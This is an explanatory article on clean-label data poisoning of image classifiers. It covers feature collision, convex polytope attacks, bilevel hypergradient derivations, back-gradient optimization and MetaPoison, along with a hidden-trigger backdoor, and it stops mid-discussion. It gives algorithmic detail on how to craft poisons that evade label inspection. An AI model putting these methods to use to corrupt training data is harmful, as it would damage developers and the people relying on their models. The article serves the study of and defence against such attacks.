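# Clean-label data poisoning by gradient matching and bilevel optimization

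## What a clean-label poison is and what the attacker can do

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker chose. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label. A photograph of a dog with barely visible changes to its pixels still shows a dog and is still labeled "dog", so a person who checks the labels finds nothing to correct. Such an example is called a clean-label poison, or a poison for short. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list.

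The attack is plausible because large training sets come from the open web and nobody looks closely at most of the images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domain names that the dataset still linked to. Closer inspection may not help much. In another test it cites, 48 professional annotators examined the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

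### Weights, loss and gradients

A classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that turn pixel values into a score for each label. Training adjusts the weights. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a set of labelled images: it is near zero when the classifier gives each correct label a high probability, and large when it gives the correct labels low ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry tells how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A step of gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

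$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of images, commonly 128, and training passes through the whole dataset many times.

Every training image moves the model's weights in a direction that depends on the image's pixels as well as its label, so an attacker who can change only the pixels can still influence how the weights change.

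### The attacker and the victim

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. In the one that Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) set out in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker picks a few training images, usually less than 1% of the total, and adds to each image $x_i$ a perturbation $\delta_i$ with

$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation bound, which is commonly set to 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker does not control the labels, which rules out the easy attack of adding the image they want misclassified to the training set under a wrong label and letting the model memorize it.

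The victim is whoever trains a model on the data. Training starts from random weights, takes the images in random order, and applies augmentation, random flips and crops that slightly change each image every time it is used. The attacker does not know these random choices in advance and must compute the poisons on their own classifier, called a surrogate model. The poisons must then work on a victim model that has not been trained yet.

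The perturbation bound keeps a poisoned image consistent with its label, but some early attacks used a loose bound or none. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reran several attacks in a common test and found that some "clean" poisons were plainly visible. One attack, which penalized large changes but set no hard limit, made a cat unrecognizable. Another, with a bound of 25.5, produced a very noisy image of an aeroplane. With a bound of 8, every attack in that round of tests became less effective.

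Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture (the arrangement of layers) but not the training run, and a black-box attacker knows neither. White-box knowledge can be realistic because many developers start from a public pretrained model, which an attacker can also download. Developers then fine-tune the model, either by training a new last layer on top of frozen earlier ones or by updating all the layers.

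When a model is trained from scratch, the attacker has no fixed set of weights to copy. All the weights start at random and change at every step, so poisons that worked on one set may not work on the next. In *MetaPoison*, Huang and Geiping (2020) described clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch as infeasible before their own.

### Three goals

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes targeted, backdoor and availability poisoning.

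A targeted attack aims at one image. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage, where the attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The picture of that bag is the target image, which the attacker never alters. "Safe" is the adversarial label, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The model behaves normally on everything else, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the attack. The effect can be narrow, which is a drawback for the attacker. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, the success rate of one early attack fell from 92% to 7%.

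In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and a source class, such as dogs, instead of a single target picture. The poisoned model classifies dogs correctly until the patch appears, then classifies them as cats. The attacker has to get the trigger into the scene at test time but need not know in advance which photograph the model will classify. Older backdoor attacks stamped the trigger onto training images and often mislabelled them too. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses a hidden trigger, which appears in no training image.

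Availability attacks lower a model's overall accuracy. Clean-label versions exist, but the damage is easy to notice because a victim can test the model on a private set of trusted images. Souri and colleagues point out that modern availability attacks also tend to perturb the entire training set, which few outsiders could do. Targeted and backdoor attacks are the realistic options for an attacker who controls a small share of the data and wants to stay unnoticed.

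### Counting successes and poisons

A targeted attack succeeds on a victim model if the model assigns the adversarial label to the target image, so each model provides one binary result. Some targets are much easier than others, and the same poisoned dataset may work in one training run and fail in the next. Geiping and colleagues therefore drew ten random cases, each with its own target, adversarial label and images to poison, and trained eight new victim models on each poisoned dataset. The attack success rate is the share of those 80 models that assigned the adversarial label to their target. The 80 results are not independent, since eight models share each target, and the error margins are wide.

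A backdoor's success rate can be measured on a single model, as the share of source-class test images with the trigger that receive the adversarial label. With only 50 poisons among the training images, the models of Souri and colleagues still classified 61% of the triggered images correctly and gave 25% the adversarial label. The remaining 14% or so received other wrong labels, which do not count as successes. A 90% success rate in a targeted attack therefore means that nine in ten attempts worked, while for a backdoor it means that the typical victim model gives nine in ten triggered images the adversarial label. In both settings, the attack must leave accuracy on ordinary images about where it was, or the victim will notice.

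The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, with a budget of 500 images, or 1% of the data. But attackers usually take all their poisons from one class, most often the class of the adversarial label, and 500 images are 10% of the 5,000 in that class. The second percentage better shows how concentrated the poisons are. At a fixed 1% budget, it grows with the number of classes, and with a hundred equal classes the attacker would have to alter every image in the chosen class to use the full budget.

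The percentage of poisoned images does not by itself determine how hard the attack is. One percent is 500 images when the victim trains on all of CIFAR-10, but only 25 in the fine-tuning test of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which uses 2,500 images. When they held the share at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks. Comparing results between papers therefore requires the number of poisons and the size of the training set as well as the percentage.

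### Feature collision, the earlier heuristic

Before anyone could attack training from scratch, the leading method relied on the structure of a classifier, so the attacker didn't have to predict how training would go. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer divides feature space among the labels with flat boundaries. Two images with nearly the same features therefore get the same label, even if they look very different to a person.

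Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a base image $b$ that belongs to the class of the adversarial label, say a frog, and a target image $x_t$, say an aeroplane. The poison is the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Minimizing the first term moves the poison next to the aeroplane in feature space. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps it looking like the frog. A victim who trains a new last layer on this image has to put it on the frog side of the boundary, and the nearby aeroplane tends to end up there too.

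With a frozen feature extractor, this can work extremely well. Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a large pretrained network, to tell dogs from fish. All 1,099 of their attacks succeeded, each with a different target and a single poison, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The task favoured the attack because the last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. The researchers caution against expecting 100% success in general.

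The attack weakens when all the layers can adjust. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network on a single poison, the early layers changed so that the poison moved back among the other frogs in feature space, while the aeroplane stayed where it was. The collision had exploited a flaw in the feature extractor, which training on the correctly labelled poison corrected. To counter this, they blended the target into 50 different base images at 30% opacity and succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. But a 30% overlay can change a pixel value by as much as 76, far more than a bound of 16 allows, and the network still started from pretrained weights.

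Two successors addressed a different weakness, the attacker's ignorance of the victim's exact feature extractor. A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may lie well away from it in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surround the target instead. Their attack, Convex Polytope, looks for poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ such that

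$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

The target's features are then a weighted average of the poisons' features. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so if it gives all the poisons one label, it gives the target that label too. This constrains the poisons less than a collision does, but the objective stops improving once the target is just inside the region they surround, and a slightly different network can put it outside. Bullseye Polytope, by Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), fixes every weight $c_j$ at $1/k$, which pulls the target to the centre of the region.

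Convex Polytope's guarantee holds only in a feature space where the poisons surround the target, but a victim who trains from scratch learns a new feature space, partly from the poisons. Geiping and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing several attack objectives in one program, keeping the surrogate and the handling of augmentation the same and changing only the objective. Their own objective, gradient matching, alters the poisons so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the adversarial gradient, which is the gradient of the loss the attacker wants to reduce. The first two columns of the table give their results on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. The other two come from the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a bound of 8. TinyImageNet has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10.

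| Attack success rate, training from scratch | ResNet-18, ε = 16 | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | CIFAR-10 benchmark | TinyImageNet benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% | 26% | 32% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% | 2.33% | 44% |
| Convex Polytope | – | – | 0.67% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | 1.25% | 52.5% | 1.33% | 4% |

On ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, the percentages amount to 72 successes in 80 trials for gradient matching, three for Bullseye Polytope and one for Poison Frogs. Feature collision did far better on the six-layer network, though the larger perturbation bound used there may explain part of that. Geiping and colleagues were testing their own attack against their own versions of its rivals, so the benchmark is a useful check, even though the two teams share a member. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, which uses a tighter bound and averages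 over three architectures, gradient matching drops to 26%, but the three attacks that both tests cover rank in the same order as on ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching by 11 successes to eight, but the test had only 25 trials, too few to rank the two. Eleven successes are still too many to dismiss, so feature collision evidently can survive training from scratch in some settings.

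## Poisoning as two nested optimization problems

Feature collision leaves the victim's training out of the calculation. The more direct approach is to include it, so that the attacker looks for perturbations that will make a model trained on the perturbed data give the target image the adversarial label. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, treat this as the basic form of data poisoning and other methods as ways to approximate it. The attacker solves

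$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{A}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) = \ell\big(f(x_t;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where the weights $\theta^*(\delta)$ are themselves the solution of the victim's problem:

$$\theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

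Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a classifier with weights $\theta$ for the image $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single image. The $N$ training images $x_i$ have correct labels $y_i$, which stay fixed. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is zero for every image the attacker does not control, and $\delta$ denotes all the perturbations. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{A}$ is low when the trained model assigns high probability to the adversarial label $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the target image $x_t$.

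This is a bilevel problem because the outer objective, $\mathcal{A}$, depends on the solution of an inner problem, the victim's training. The perturbations affect $\mathcal{A}$ only by changing the trained weights. For a backdoor, $\mathcal{A}$ becomes the average loss over many images that contain the trigger. For an availability attack, the attacker maximizes the loss on ordinary images.

Trial and error is impractical because testing a single choice of $\delta$ takes a full training run, and 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. The attacker needs the gradient of $\mathcal{A}$ with respect to all those values, which is called the hypergradient.

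### Deriving the hypergradient

If training reaches an exact minimum, the training gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*(\delta),\delta\big) = 0$$

This holds for every $\delta$, so when the attacker changes a pixel slightly, the weights must shift by just enough to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} + G = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}, \qquad G = \nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

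The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. The mixed derivative $G$ describes how the training gradient changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. Solving for $d\theta^*/d\delta$ and applying the chain rule to $\mathcal{A}$ yields

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{A} = -\,G^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{A}$$

The last factor is the adversarial gradient. The inverse Hessian accounts for the effect of the rest of the training data. The same small push moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. To use the formula, the attacker takes a small step against the hypergradient, shrinks any perturbations that exceed the bound, retrains the model and repeats.

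Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, prove a version of this formula for poisons that keep their labels. The proof assumes a smooth loss, weights at which the training gradient is exactly zero, and an invertible Hessian.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single weight that predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. One training point has input 1 and label 1. The poison has input $x$, which the attacker can change, and also has label 1. The victim adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and minimizes

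$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta x-1)^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(2+x^2)\,\theta-(1+x)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\theta^* = \frac{1+x}{2+x^2}$$

which is 2/3 at $x=1$, so the model predicts 2.000 for the input 3. Suppose the attacker wants that prediction to be lower. The Hessian is $2+x^2=3$ and the mixed derivative is $2\theta x-1=1/3$, so $d\theta^*/dx=-1/9$. The prediction is $3\theta$, so the adversarial gradient is 3 and the hypergradient is $-1/3$. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower the prediction by about 0.033, to 1.967. Retraining gives 1.963. The label of the poison is 1 throughout.

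The same example shows how following the hypergradient can miss the best attack. If $x$ had no bound, an attacker who started at $x=1$ and followed the hypergradient would keep raising $x$, and the prediction would fall towards 0. The lowest possible prediction is about −0.55, at $x\approx-2.73$, but on the way there from $x=1$ the prediction rises to 2.05. The victim's problem is convex, meaning that its loss has a single valley, but the attacker's is not, as is usually the case. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that the bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that gradient methods can only be expected to find local optima.

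### Attacks on convex models

The first attacks of this kind targeted models for which the assumptions hold, at least approximately. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They differentiated its optimality conditions and moved one poison step by step in the direction that most increased the error. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one poison to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack was not clean-label, because the poison started as a digit with the wrong label, which by itself caused part of the increase in error. The optimization then visibly changed the digit's shape, so that a 7 labelled as a 1, for example, gradually came to look more like a 1.

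*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) turned the idea into a general method for convex models. The attacker minimizes the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants, plus a penalty on the size of the changes to the data. The method replaces the inner problem with the victim's optimality conditions and computes the gradient by the same implicit differentiation.

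Two of their demonstrations changed no labels. In one, the attacker wanted a spam filter based on logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, to ignore the word "credit". The optimized attack made the word less frequent in spam and more frequent in ordinary mail. On the measure in the attacker's objective, where lower is better, these changes scored 232, against 390 for simply deleting the word from all the data. In the other, the attacker made alcohol content look like the only factor in wine quality, scoring 370 against 515 for a simpler method. But this attacker could alter any training example and knew the victim's learning algorithm exactly, which is a much more permissive threat model than one with a 1% poison budget.

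These methods don't guarantee that the attack they find is the best one. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to find an attack they could prove was the best. Their attacker adds points whose labels are fixed in advance but whose features can take any value in the allowed range, so the attack isn't clean-label in the strict sense. They replaced the inner problem with its optimality condition and rewrote the result, without approximation, so that the only non-convex parts left are products of pairs of variables. A general-purpose solver can then search for the best attack while computing an upper limit on what any attack could achieve.

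Local search was already effective. With poisons equal to 20% of the clean training set, average accuracy on a banknote-forgery dataset fell by 29 percentage points. At 5%, it fell by 26 points on a spam dataset but by only 1.4 on a breast-cancer dataset. Most of these attacks took less than a second to compute. Proving that an attack was the best possible was much harder, and none of the 128 solver runs did so within an hour. With the new formulation, the upper bound on the attacker's objective was between 4.2% and 78.3% above the value for the best attack found. With the direct formulation, the gap reached 227%. The smallest gap was on a dataset of stock-market movements, where the clean model was only 51% accurate and an attack could therefore reduce accuracy very little.

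The position is similar for simpler models. Moreira Costa and colleagues report that a 2025 study of ridge regression with categorical features solved only toy examples to global optimality, and that a 2026 attack on linear regression outperformed an earlier algorithm. An attacker doesn't need a proof of optimality, since a good local attack is enough. The upper limits matter more to a defender who wants to know the worst a given number of poisons could do.

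In other recent work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made the attacker's objective more realistic by weighing the damage against the risk of detection. They attacked regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and tested three defences that discard or discount suspicious training points. When the attacker gave most weight to staying hidden, most of the defences made predictions worse than they would have been with no defence, partly because they threw out genuine data. The attacker could change the labels as well as the inputs and sometimes controlled a large share of the data, so the results are weak evidence about small clean-label attacks.

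### Which assumptions deep networks break

Training of a deep network usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The loss is not convex, so at the stopping point it may curve downwards in some directions. It may also be flat in others, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. Different random starts lead to different final weights, so there is no single function $\theta^*(\delta)$ to differentiate. Many networks also have kinks, where the second derivative does not exist.

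The size of the Hessian is a separate obstacle. For a model with $p$ weights, computing and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to avoid building the Hessian $H$. The formula needs only the product $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}$, which solves $Hv=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}$. Iterative methods can approximate $v$ using only products of $H$ with a vector, and each product takes about as long per training example as computing a gradient. If the Hessian has negative curvature, adding a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, can make the problem solvable.

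Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain models. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one example had slightly more weight or slightly different values. For a change in pixel values, the estimate has the same formula as the hypergradient, and Koh and Liang note that it is equivalent to the earlier attacks on convex models.

They also tested the approximation when its assumptions fail, on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted effect of removing an image had a correlation of 0.86 with the effect they measured by retraining. This is encouraging, but the retraining started from the existing weights, which is an easier test than training from scratch.

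Their poisoning experiment used a pretrained Inception network and 1,800 images of dogs and fish. Shafahi and colleagues later succeeded every time on a similar task. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they changed one training image, kept its label, and retrained the last layer after every step. Changing one image flipped 57% of the predictions, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

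However, the victim trained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression, so the inner problem was convex. The perturbations were also so small that the altered images rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, and saving them as ordinary 8-bit images would erase the attack. The experiment shows how sensitive a trained last layer can be to its data, but not that an attacker could deliver these poisons through image files on the web.

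### Back-gradient optimization

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that training reach an exact minimum. It replaced the inner problem with $T$ steps of gradient descent and applied the chain rule to those steps, from last to first. This normally requires storing the weights from every step, which takes a lot of memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimization instead recovers them by running the training backwards.

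The calculation starts from the final weights $\theta_T$, with $u=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}(\theta_T)$ and $h=0$. At each backward step $t$, it makes three updates, in this order:

$$h \leftarrow h-\alpha\,G_t^{\top}u, \qquad u \leftarrow u-\alpha H_t u, \qquad \theta_{t-1} \leftarrow \theta_t+\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the training step size, and $G_t$ and $H_t$ are the mixed derivative and the Hessian at $\theta_t$. The first update adds the poison's influence through that training step. The second carries the adversarial gradient back to the step before, and the third approximately undoes the weight update. The final $h$ is an estimate of the hypergradient. The method never inverts the Hessian, and its running time grows linearly with $T$. In the ridge example, ten steps of size 0.1 at the exact solution give $d\theta/dx=-0.108$, close to the true value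 of $-0.111$.

The method worked well on small models. On a spam dataset with 100 clean training emails, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units reached 25%. On handwritten digits, poisons making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of logistic regression. All these attacks started from copies of training examples with their labels changed, so none of them was clean-label.

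The same researchers then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, differentiating through all its layers. They added ten poisons to 1,000 images of three digits, and the error hardly changed. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, while random label changes raised it only to 2.1%. Goldblum and colleagues later wrote that the method had been applied only to a single-layer network, overlooking this test on a convolutional network.

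Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient to poisoning, but they called their experiments preliminary and limited the claim to cases where poisons made up a very small share of the training data. Their caution was justified, because they had tested only one network on a simple task, with five splits of the data, and had optimized the poisons one at a time in two passes to save computation. Their attacker also aimed to raise the error on all test images. Gradient matching later worked on a much larger network with a similar share of poisons, but it had to change the prediction for only one image.

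## Differentiating through a few training steps

Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through 60 to 200 steps of training to attack neural networks. In MetaPoison, Huang and Geiping cut the number to two, producing the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. The attacker looks for pixel changes that slightly lower the attacker's loss after two more steps from many different points in training, rather than trying to predict the fully trained model. These small effects add up over the roughly 80,000 steps the victim takes on the poisoned data.

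### One update of the poisons

The attacker starts with a partly trained surrogate, with weights $\theta_0$, and the current perturbations $\delta$. One update goes as follows:

1. Copy the surrogate's weights, so that the surrogate itself stays unchanged.
2. Train the copy for two steps on clean images and poisons mixed together.
3. Compute the attacker's loss on the target image.
4. Differentiate that loss back through both training steps to the pixels of the poisons.
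5. Change the pixels to lower the loss, and shrink any change that exceeds the allowed bound.

Researchers call this unrolling, because they write the training steps out as one long computation and differentiate the whole of it. With step size $\alpha$, the two steps are

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_0,\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,\delta)$$

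and the attacker wants $\mathcal{A}(\theta_2)$ to be low. The starting weights do not depend on the poisons, because the surrogate has trained only on clean images. A change in the pixels affects $\theta_2$ in two ways. It alters the second training gradient directly, and it also alters the first one, so that the second step starts from a different $\theta_1$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{A}=-\alpha\,G_1^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}(\theta_2)\;-\;\alpha\,G_0^{\top}\,(I-\alpha H_1)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}(\theta_2)$$

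Here $G_0$ and $G_1$ are the mixed second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and $H_1$ is its Hessian at $\theta_1$. The Hessian appears because the first step changes the weights from which the second step starts. With a single step, only a mixed derivative would remain, and lowering $\mathcal{A}$ would mean aligning the poisons' training gradient more closely with the adversarial gradient, which is the idea behind gradient matching.

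The attacker needs only products of these matrices with a vector, as in back-gradient optimization. Two steps are also few enough to keep all the intermediate weights in memory. Goldblum and colleagues note that MetaPoison optimizes all the poisons together instead of one at a time.

The equations treat each step as using the whole training set. In practice, each step uses a batch of 125 images, and the attacker repeats the calculation on new batches until it has gone through the whole set once. Huang and Geiping define $\mathcal{A}$ as a loss that is negative when the model gives the target image the adversarial label and positive when it gives any other label.

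### Why one surrogate is not enough

Poisons computed on a single surrogate overfit to it. They lower the attacker's loss for that network's weights at that point in training but have little effect on a network that starts from other random weights, and the poisoner can't control the victim's random choices. Most other uses of unrolling, such as tuning a learning rate, avoid this problem because the same person runs both the inner training and the outer optimization.

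Huang and Geiping therefore use 24 surrogates at different stages of training, the first after one epoch, the next after two, and so on. The attacker runs the two-step look-ahead on every surrogate and changes the poisons to lower the average of the 24 losses. Between updates, each surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean images. A surrogate that reaches the end of the range restarts from new random weights. Roughly one surrogate restarts at each update, so over the 60 updates of a standard run the attacker tests the poisons on dozens of random starts. This takes more computing time, since every update needs a look-ahead on all 24 surrogates.

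Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective in the researchers' tests, and the success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at about 24. The evidence that resetting the weights helps is weaker. The success rate was 60% with resets and 51% without them, over 100 victim training runs. Sampling error is about five percentage points for a rate based on 100 runs, so chance could explain much of the gap.

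Even 24 surrogates cover only part of a victim's training. They stop after about 24 epochs, while the victims in these experiments train for 200. They also train on poisons only during the two look-ahead steps, whereas the poisons influence a victim's weights from the first epoch.

### How much an image may change

MetaPoison combines two kinds of change. A poison made from the image $x$ is

$$x_p=f_g(x)+\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 8$$

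The function $f_g$ replaces each colour in the image with a nearby one, using the same replacement for every pixel of that colour. It works in LUV, a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to a person. Each colour coordinate can shift by at most 0.04. Laidlaw and Feizi, who devised this kind of recolouring, allowed shifts of up to 0.06.

Because the two changes add up, a pixel can change by more than the bound of 8. The results are therefore not strictly comparable with those of attacks that must keep the total change within 8. On one bird, the attack still had some success with a bound of 2 and a colour limit of 0.02, and looser bounds made it stronger.

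### Results when the attacker knows the architecture

Huang and Geiping altered dog images to make models classify a bird as a dog, and frog images to make them classify an aeroplane as a frog. For each pair of classes, they took the first ten test images of the target class, computed separate poisons for each, and trained six victim models per target on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Each success rate is therefore based on 60 models but only ten targets. The victims had the same architecture as the surrogates, started from new random weights, and were trained without augmentation.

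At a poison budget of 1%, success rates ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. ResNet20, a 20-layer network, gave the adversarial label in 72% of the dog-and-bird trials. Success fell most sharply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks still worked at 0.01%, which is five images. A single altered dog image occasionally fooled ResNet20, while feature collision never succeeded on the dog-and-bird pair. Ordinary accuracy fell noticeably only at a budget of 10%, when all 5,000 training images of a class were altered.

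For these tests, the attacker computed 5,000 poisons together and used a subset for each smaller budget. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 computed on their own. The researchers suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimization easier. It also helps that a subset works when an attacker posts poisons on the web, because a victim may not collect all of them.

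The poisons had to counteract ordinary training, which raised the attacker's loss for one bird to about 12 in 72 ResNet20 models trained on clean data. With a 0.5% poison budget the loss stayed near zero, and with 5% it fell to about −6. Accuracy on the training data and on held-out images looked the same in all three cases, so a victim would not have noticed the poisoning from those curves.

Most of the variation came from the targets and from the victims' training. Huang and Geiping computed poisons for the same bird six times with different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each set. The losses had almost identical distributions. Success varied much more from one aeroplane to another. A smaller study covered all pairs of classes, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a 10% budget. Trucks were the hardest images to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. The two pairs in the main tests were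 about average, with dog-and-bird slightly more vulnerable than frog-and-aeroplane.

MetaPoison had lower success rates in a later test by Geiping and colleagues, whose team included everyone who wrote the MetaPoison paper. At a 1% budget, it succeeded in 42.5% of trials on ResNet-18 with a bound of 16 and in 35% on a six-layer network with a bound of 32. Gradient matching succeeded more than twice as often in the same tests. The victims were trained with augmentation and the targets were random, which may explain part of the drop from the original results. The standard errors for MetaPoison were large, at 8 and 11 percentage points.

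Fine-tuning is much easier to attack because the attacker can start from the same pretrained weights as the victim. Huang and Geiping repeated the whole-network test of Shafahi and colleagues, without recolouring, and achieved a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. They did this without blending the target into the poisons, which feature collision had required. MetaPoison's poisons also worked, to varying degrees, on other architectures, under changed training settings and on Google's Cloud AutoML service.

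### Other goals

Feature collision pulls the target towards the class of the poisons, so the adversarial label has to be that class. In MetaPoison, the attacker can choose the loss and the poisoned classes separately, which allows other kinds of attack.

In self-concealment, the attacker poisons images from the target's own class so that the model misclassifies the target. Someone might submit altered photos of themselves to a face recognition system so that it fails to identify them later. The attacker minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the target's true label. The attack succeeded in 100% of trials for a bird and 95% for an aeroplane, with 20 victims each. But any wrong label counted as a success, and the 10% budget covered every training image of the target's class. A person could plausibly control all the training photos of themselves, but an attacker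 is much less likely to control every bird image in a public dataset.

The multi-class scheme spreads the poisons over all ten classes, which would help an attacker when a dataset has so many classes that no single one holds enough images. Huang and Geiping altered 500 images in each CIFAR-10 class, again 10% of the data, and tried each of the nine possible adversarial labels for a bird. On average, 40–50% of the victim models predicted the attacker's chosen label.

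Broader goals were harder to achieve. Attacks on several targets at once had success rates of at least 10%, but attempts to raise the error on all images increased it by only a few percentage points. Huang and Geiping attribute this to the number of constraints, since the same poisons have to change the predictions for many images.

### Where the poisons lie in feature space

MetaPoison can move a target across the boundary between two classes without placing any poison near it in feature space. Huang and Geiping plotted the features from the layer before the classifier for a successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons. The poisons did not overlap with the target or lie among the other images of its class, but after fine-tuning, the target had moved to the poisons' side of the boundary. The poisons had changed the feature extractor, whereas feature collision relies on the extractor staying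 nearly fixed.

In a successful attack on a network trained from scratch, by contrast, the 50 poisons lay among images of the target's class in the early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer. Even there, they were closer to the target's class than a typical image of their own class was. The researchers infer that the poisons take on some of the target's features, although no term in the attacker's loss encourages this.

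Both findings come from two-dimensional projections of single attacks. Points that coincide in feature space also coincide in any projection, so the first plot rules out an exact collision in that attack. The evidence that the poisons resemble the target in early layers is weaker, because points can look close in a projection and still be far apart.

### How much a two-step look-ahead misses

Huang and Geiping defend the choice of two steps by claiming that the error falls exponentially with the number of steps $K$, that long unrolls suffer from numerical error, and that a small $K$ reduces overfitting. The works they cite contain no tests of poisons, and each supports a narrower claim.

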